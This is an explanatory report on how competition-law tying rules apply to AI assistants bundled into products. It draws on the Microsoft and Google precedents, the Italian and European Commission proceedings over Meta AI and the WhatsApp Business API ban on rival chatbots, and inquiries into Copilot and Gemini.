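Tying means supplying one product only together with another. Most tying is lawful. Shoes come with laces and phones with cameras, and few customers would want them sold separately. Tying can break competition law when a company with power over one product uses that power to win customers for another. The Australian dispute over Copilot falls under consumer law, which is mainly about whether a company misled its customers. Competition law is about whether rivals kept a fair chance to win customers, so a company can describe a new AI feature accurately and still tie it unlawfully.

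### The American test

The leading US case concerned anaesthetists. A hospital in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, required surgical patients to use the one firm of anaesthetists it had a contract with. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist the hospital had turned away, sued. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court kept a strict rule that condemns tying without a full inquiry into its effects, but only if the plaintiff proves four things:

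1. The seller is supplying two separate products. This depends on whether enough customers want the second item on its own to make it worth selling that way.
2. The seller has market power over the tying product, the one customers came for.
3. The seller uses that power to force customers to take the tied product. Lawyers call this coercion.
4. The tie affects a substantial volume of commerce in the tied product. This is a low bar, and in a 1962 case about films for television the Court accepted about $60,800.

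The Court agreed with Hyde that anaesthesia was a separate service, because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist. But he lost because the hospital had too little market power to force patients to use its anaesthetists. Other hospitals treated 70% of the patients living in the parish.

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) relaxed the rule for some software. Microsoft had built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, and a trial judge had found this unlawful under the strict rule. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that the test for separate products relies on past buying habits. The first company to combine two products will therefore always face evidence that people used to buy them separately, even if the combination is better. For "platform software", such as an operating system on which other programs run, the court required plaintiffs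 to show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. The government then dropped the tying claim.

Microsoft still lost on a related claim that it had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. It had left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and had mixed the browser's code with Windows code so that deleting the browser's files would cripple the computer. A company that builds an AI assistant into an operating system could face the same accusation. The makers of a word processor or a messaging app would first have to persuade a court that their product counts as platform software.

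### The European test

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. Microsoft was again the test case, this time over Windows Media Player, which came with every copy of Windows. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld the European Commission's finding of unlawful tying. The Commission had to prove that:

- the two products were separate;
- Microsoft was dominant in the market for the tying product;
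- customers could not get the tying product without the tied one; and
- the tie foreclosed competition, meaning that it made it harder for rivals to reach customers.

Microsoft could still have avoided liability with an objective justification, but it failed to convince the court. It had argued that the player cost nothing extra, that nobody had to use it, and that people could download a rival. The court replied that computer makers could not get Windows without the player. This matters for AI assistants, which companies often add at no charge and users can ignore.

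The remedy was disappointing. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player but charged the same price for it, and computer makers ordered fewer than 2,000 copies.

In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android, its phone operating system. Manufacturers that wanted Google's app store also had to install its search app and Chrome browser. In September 2022 the General Court upheld the findings on tying, but it rejected a separate finding on revenue-sharing payments and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. It accepted that people tend to stay with the apps they find on a new phone, and that rivals had not been able to make up for this through downloads or deals of their own. Google appealed to the Court of Justice. In June 2025 Juliane Kokott, one of that court's Advocates General, advised it in a non-binding opinion to dismiss the appeal.

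### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its chatbot, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. It put a coloured ring on the main screen and a prompt to ask Meta AI in the search bar. Users had not requested these additions and could not remove them. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), opened a case on 22 July, and its officers inspected Meta's Italian offices a week later.

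AGCM based its case on the tying test and cited the 2007 Microsoft judgment. It considered WhatsApp and Meta AI separate products because people use WhatsApp to reach friends and Meta AI to get answers, and because Meta also offered Meta AI on a separate website. It considered Meta dominant because about 90% of Italians use WhatsApp every month. Users had no real choice, since the Meta AI ring stayed on the screen even if they added ChatGPT to WhatsApp as a contact.

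The last step was to assess the effect on rivals. WhatsApp's users became potential users of Meta AI almost immediately, and could reach it with far less effort than another chatbot. Meta AI also remembers what people share, so its answers may improve with use and make them reluctant to leave. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025) describes this as a risk of users becoming "locked in".

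Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had similarly told investors in April 2025 that he expected an assistant's memory of earlier conversations to become a reason to prefer it over others. AGCM later used his remarks as evidence.

### The ban on rival assistants

Companies message their customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. On 15 October 2025 Meta barred AI providers from using it if AI was the main thing they offered, and gave itself sole discretion to decide whether it was. A restaurant could still use a chatbot to take orders, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The ban applied to new services immediately, and existing ones had until 15 January 2026.

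AGCM added the ban to its case in November, and on 22 December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. It treated the ban as a refusal of access, in which a company keeps other companies' products out, rather than as tying, in which it attaches its own product to one that customers already want. To end the refusal, Meta would have to let ChatGPT back in but could keep the coloured ring, whereas ending the tie would require it to let people use WhatsApp without Meta AI.

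Bundling an assistant and banning its rivals can reinforce each other. Before the ban, a WhatsApp user who disliked Meta AI could talk to a rival in the same app, which made the built-in assistant less of a threat to competition.

European courts are usually cautious about condemning a company for refusing access, because companies are normally free to decide who uses their property. In *Bronner* (1998), a case about newspaper deliveries, the Court of Justice held that access must be indispensable to the rival. In February 2025 it relaxed this requirement in a case about Google's system for car screens, which Google had designed for other companies' apps as well as its own. The law firm Steptoe notes that it is easier to condemn a company for withdrawing access than for never giving it.

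WhatsApp's history complicates Meta's position on this point. According to AGCM's December decision (AGCM, 2025), Meta had promoted chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022, and in November 2024 it stopped charging for their replies. The Spanish company Elcano launched its assistant, Luzia, there in April 2023. Elcano's payments to Meta for Luzia rose from about $5,000 to more than $1 million a month in little over a year. When Elcano tried to move users to its own app in 2024, monthly users fell by 50–60%.

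### The Commission takes over

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering every country in the European Economic Area except Italy. It acted after complaints, including one from the developer of Poke, an assistant for messaging apps, according to GDN Online. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) sets out its preliminary view that Meta was probably dominant and probably abusing its position by refusing access.

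On 4 March Meta lifted the ban but began charging general-purpose assistants a fee. In April the Commission rejected this offer because it considered the fee equivalent to the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). In May Meta offered a month of free access (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

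On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose temporarily when it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, argued that one company could come to dominate the market before a normal investigation ended. If Meta disobeys, it could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

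Italy had dropped its case the day before because the Commission's investigation now covered the country (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). The Italian inquiry into tying therefore ended without a ruling. The Commission has described its own case as one about refusal of access. It says it is still investigating "all parts of the case" (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*), but it has not publicly accused Meta of tying.

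Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Steptoe points to an encouraging precedent for Meta from 2001, when the court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months. The Commission eventually withdrew those measures. On 20 October the Commission published its full decision against Meta, which rejected the company's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

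### Meta's defence

Meta told AGCM that WhatsApp is a marginal channel for chatbots. Gemini comes with Android phones, ChatGPT is available on Apple's, and the two chatbots account for 98% of web traffic to AI chatbots in Italy. Meta also argued that people can download another chatbot in moments, and that use of Meta AI on WhatsApp in Italy was falling. The ban affected fewer than ten of the roughly 600,000 business accounts in the EU that use the API.

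The last figure is accurate but is a poor measure of the ban's effect, because one account can serve millions of people. OpenAI told AGCM that ChatGPT had gained tens of millions of users on WhatsApp since late 2024, most of them new to ChatGPT. Meta's argument about other channels is stronger for OpenAI, which became the market leader without WhatsApp, than for Poke, which was designed to work inside messaging apps. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 supports both sides, because it describes WhatsApp both as a way to counter Meta's distribution advantage and as a place to find new users before moving them to OpenAI's own app.

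Meta argues that WhatsApp's systems were not built for general-purpose chatbots, and that these chatbots caused disruptions even at low levels of use. OpenAI found this implausible. ChatGPT had a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, compared with more than two billion for WhatsApp as a whole, and OpenAI's own servers did the heavy computing. OpenAI had also offered to help pay.

Meta's complaint about free access is harder to dismiss. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's claim that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. A dominant company may normally charge for its services, and Meta had charged chatbots before November 2024, so the dispute is partly about whether the new fee was an ordinary price or a barrier to rivals. Ribera said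 rivals could not sustain the fee but gave reporters no figures. The Commission will need to prove this to a higher standard in its final decision.

### Inquiries into Copilot and Gemini

No court or authority appears to have ruled that building Copilot or Gemini into another product is unlawful tying. The closest is a remedy in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from requiring phone makers to install the Gemini app in order to get its app store or any other Google app. He also prohibited exclusive deals for Gemini.

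The case was not about AI, but Mehta saw chatbots as possible challengers to Google's search engine and wanted to stop Google from using the same tactics on them. Google was already paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. Google is still allowed to make such payments, as long as the phone maker remains free to install rivals. Both sides have appealed.

In January 2026 the European Commission began a procedure under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, to specify how Google must give other AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. This access matters because an assistant that can respond to a spoken wake word or act inside other apps is more useful than one that can't, even if both are free to download.

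The closest precedent for Microsoft is the case over Teams, its program for chat and video meetings. The Commission had objected to Microsoft supplying Teams with its Office programs. In September 2025 Microsoft promised to sell versions of Office without Teams at a lower price for seven years. This avoids the weakness of the Media Player remedy, because customers who leave out Teams now save money.

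US authorities are looking at Copilot more directly. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the FTC had demanded information from Microsoft's competitors, including about the bundling of AI with Windows and Office. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority said it planned to examine Microsoft's position in business software, including Copilot. These inquiries are separate from the consumer cases over Copilot's price in Australia, Italy and Britain.

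### When data is the tied product

A company can also use one service to obtain data that people would not otherwise hand over. In *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World*, Condorelli and Padilla (2020) call one form of this "privacy policy tying", in which a company that dominates one market enters another and requires people to let it combine their data from both.

Suppose a photo-filter app costs $1.50 a year per user to run and earns $1 from adverts, so an independent company has to charge at least $0.50 to break even. A dominant search company launches its own filter app, whose privacy policy lets it combine people's photos with their searches. The combined data makes its search adverts worth $2 more per user, so it can give the app away and still make $1.50 per user.

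| | Independent filter app | Search company's filter app |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per user | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Income from the app's own adverts | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Extra income from search adverts | none | $2.00 |
| Result if the app is free | loses $0.50 | gains $1.50 |

The independent app may fail even if its filters are better. The search company also becomes harder to challenge in its original market, because a new search engine won't have the photos. But the same numbers could come from a healthy market, in which people get a free app and more relevant adverts. Supporting the theory therefore requires evidence that the company shuts rivals out, and that people would have refused to have their data combined if they could.

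Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, brought the best-known case about this kind of condition. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from making its service conditional on combining people's Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites. The authority relied on a ban on exploiting customers, supported by data protection law, and did not call the practice tying. The German Federal Court of Justice came closer to treating it as tying in 2020, when it objected that people had to accept a service personalised using their activity across the internet and could not choose one based only on what they shared on Facebook.

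In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities may take data protection rules into account. It added that people must be able to refuse data uses a service doesn't need and still use the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses. The Bundeskartellamt closed its case against Meta in October 2024, after Meta gave users more control. The Digital Markets Act now similarly requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data across their services.

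Courts may resist treating data as a tied product. The traditional test is whether customers want to buy the second item separately, but people supply permission to use their own data rather than buy it, so an American court would probably find the theory a poor fit with *Jefferson Parish*. The German approach avoids this difficulty because an unfair condition can be unlawful without a second product.

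### Three examples

Applied to three AI features, the tests give quite different results:

| | Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Meta AI in WhatsApp | A hidden age model in the filter app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate products? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Power over the main product? | Likely for office work, less clear at home | Likely in Europe | No |
| Could customers refuse? | Some could, if they found the plan without it | No, but they could ignore it | No, because they didn't know about it |
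| Rivals shut out? | Possible, but unproven | Plausible, especially with the ban | Hardly |

Copilot easily passes the first test, because Microsoft used to sell a version of it to households as a separate subscription. Microsoft's power over home users is less certain, since they can write documents in Google's free programs. The refusal test is more complicated. Existing Australian subscribers could keep Microsoft 365 without Copilot, so a strict reading would find no tie for them, but new subscribers did not have that option. A plaintiff would also have to show that rivals such as ChatGPT lost a significant number of users, which is difficult because ChatGPT is far more popular than Copilot.

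Meta AI is the strongest of the three cases under the European test, but its weak point is the effect on rivals. According to AGCM, between 500,000 and one million Italians used Meta AI on WhatsApp each day in November 2025, and between 50,000 and 500,000 used ChatGPT there. That gap fits the theory that a prominent button draws people in. But most ChatGPT users are outside WhatsApp, so the figures don't show that the button reduced the total use of other chatbots. The case would be weaker under American law, because many Americans use iMessage instead and nobody has to use Meta AI to send a message.

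The filter app's age model fails nearly every test for unlawful tying. Developers buy face models, but the app's users aren't shopping for an estimate of their own age. The app has many competitors, and no seller of age estimates lost a customer. A more powerful company would not necessarily be tying unlawfully either. Meta is much more powerful, but it had not offered anyone NameTag, the dormant face-recognition system in its glasses app, so NameTag could not have taken customers from a rival.

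### Can a hidden feature coerce anyone?

Coercion normally involves a customer who faces a condition and gives in. The hospital's patients knew they would have to use its anaesthetists. A person who doesn't know about a face model hasn't given in to anything, so an American court would find no evidence of pressure. This is odd, because a company that hides a feature completely has a better defence against a tying claim than one that openly forces it on people, even though hiding it leaves them with less choice.

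European law can avoid part of this problem. It is enough that customers could not get the main product without the other one, whether or not they knew about it. But the Commission still has to prove foreclosure, and secrecy makes foreclosure less likely. Meta AI can draw people away from ChatGPT because they see its button every day. A model that nobody sees can't attract users, so it usually harms the people it analyses rather than its competitors.

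Concealment can support a tying claim in other ways. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), independent repair companies accused Kodak of selling photocopier parts only to customers who did not hire them for repairs. Kodak argued that it had no power over its customers because they could have chosen another brand. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial, partly because buyers might not have been able to work out the lifetime cost of a machine in advance. By the same reasoning, a company may gain market power over people who learn about a condition only after they have stored years of photos or messages in its product.

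Hiding the alternative to a bundle is also different from hiding a feature in it. Microsoft's subscribers knew about Copilot and its price but, if the Australian regulator is right, didn't know they could refuse it. A customer who wrongly believes that two products come only as a package will act as if the seller had tied them. Hiding the alternative therefore fits the idea of coercion much better than hiding a face model does, although this argument is largely untested.

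Hidden data collection is the other exception. If a dominant app secretly estimates its users' ages and uses the results to sell adverts, rival sellers could complain of foreclosure, because they lose business to a company with information they can't get. Users would find it far simpler to claim under data protection or consumer law, because neither requires them to prove that the company is dominant.

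### The efficiency defence

Companies defend bundles by pointing to their benefits. An assistant inside a messaging app can translate a message without the user copying it elsewhere, and one inside a spreadsheet can work on the figures directly. Installing one product is simpler than installing two, and the company has only one to keep secure. These benefits are real for people who want the assistant. Meta told AGCM that limits on further integration would stifle innovation and deprive users of a better experience.

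Economists have also long doubted that tying is profitable. A monopolist that already charges as much as people will pay for its main product must lower the price if it forces an unwanted extra on them. On this view, a company that bundles anyway probably does so because the combination is cheaper or better.

The argument is weaker when the main product is free. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon, 2021) shows why. Suppose each regular user of an assistant brings in $5 a year from adverts. Competing companies would like to pay people up to $5 to choose their assistant, but cash payments would attract fake accounts, so the price stays at zero and the winner keeps the $5. A company with a dominant free messaging app can't profit from its dominance by raising the app's price. But if it ties its own assistant to the app, it can collect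 the $5 even if a competitor's assistant is better.

The most useful test of an efficiency claim is whether the benefit depends on the tie. European law accepts an efficiency justification only if the company could not have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Microsoft lost on this point over Media Player, since computer makers could have installed the player for customers who wanted it. The translation feature in the messaging app would work just as well if other users could remove the assistant. Letting users remove it, or choose another assistant for the same button, would keep most of the benefit with few drawbacks. The main exception is a feature so deeply built in that removing it breaks something else, though a court should check whether the company had a good reason for designing it that way.

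The defence has little value for a hidden feature. A company can hardly argue that people benefit from an age estimate they don't know about, unless the estimate does something for them, such as blocking adult content.

### What a tying investigation can uncover

Investigators in a competition case can demand documents and search offices, and they sometimes learn things about a product that its users couldn't. AGCM tried to find out whether Meta was training its AI on WhatsApp users' conversations with Meta AI, and found that Meta's notices were inconsistent. Meta told users in the first chat message that it would not use the conversation to improve the service. But users could follow Meta's policies to a form for objecting to such use, and Meta stated on its privacy pages that it did train on people's interactions with its AI.

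Meta later told AGCM that it was not "at the moment" training on Italian users' conversations. This is more than users would have learned from the notices, but it is Meta's own statement and covers only the time when it was made. AGCM closed its case without publishing a finding on whether Meta trained on these conversations.

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that data could flow to Facebook from websites where visitors saw no Facebook button or logo. It documented this undisclosed collection because the data helped to explain Facebook's power.

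In the American competition case against Microsoft, the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote a program to remove Internet Explorer from Windows, to test the company's claim that the two were inseparable. Microsoft showed the court a video meant to show that the program slowed Windows down, but its witness admitted under questioning that the video was unreliable. An expert could examine an AI assistant in the same way, by removing its code or blocking its model and recording which other functions stop working.

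Such cases are a poor way to search for hidden functions in general. Authorities investigate only companies that may be dominant, and they focus on the questions that matter to rivals. Elcano, OpenAI and Poke's developer took part in the Italian case because they had lost access to customers. A dormant face model or a stored age estimate would not give competitors a similar reason to complain. Companies can also keep much of the evidence confidential. AGCM's published decision leaves out the share of Italian WhatsApp users who use Meta AI and part of what Meta told the authority about the strain on Meta's systems.
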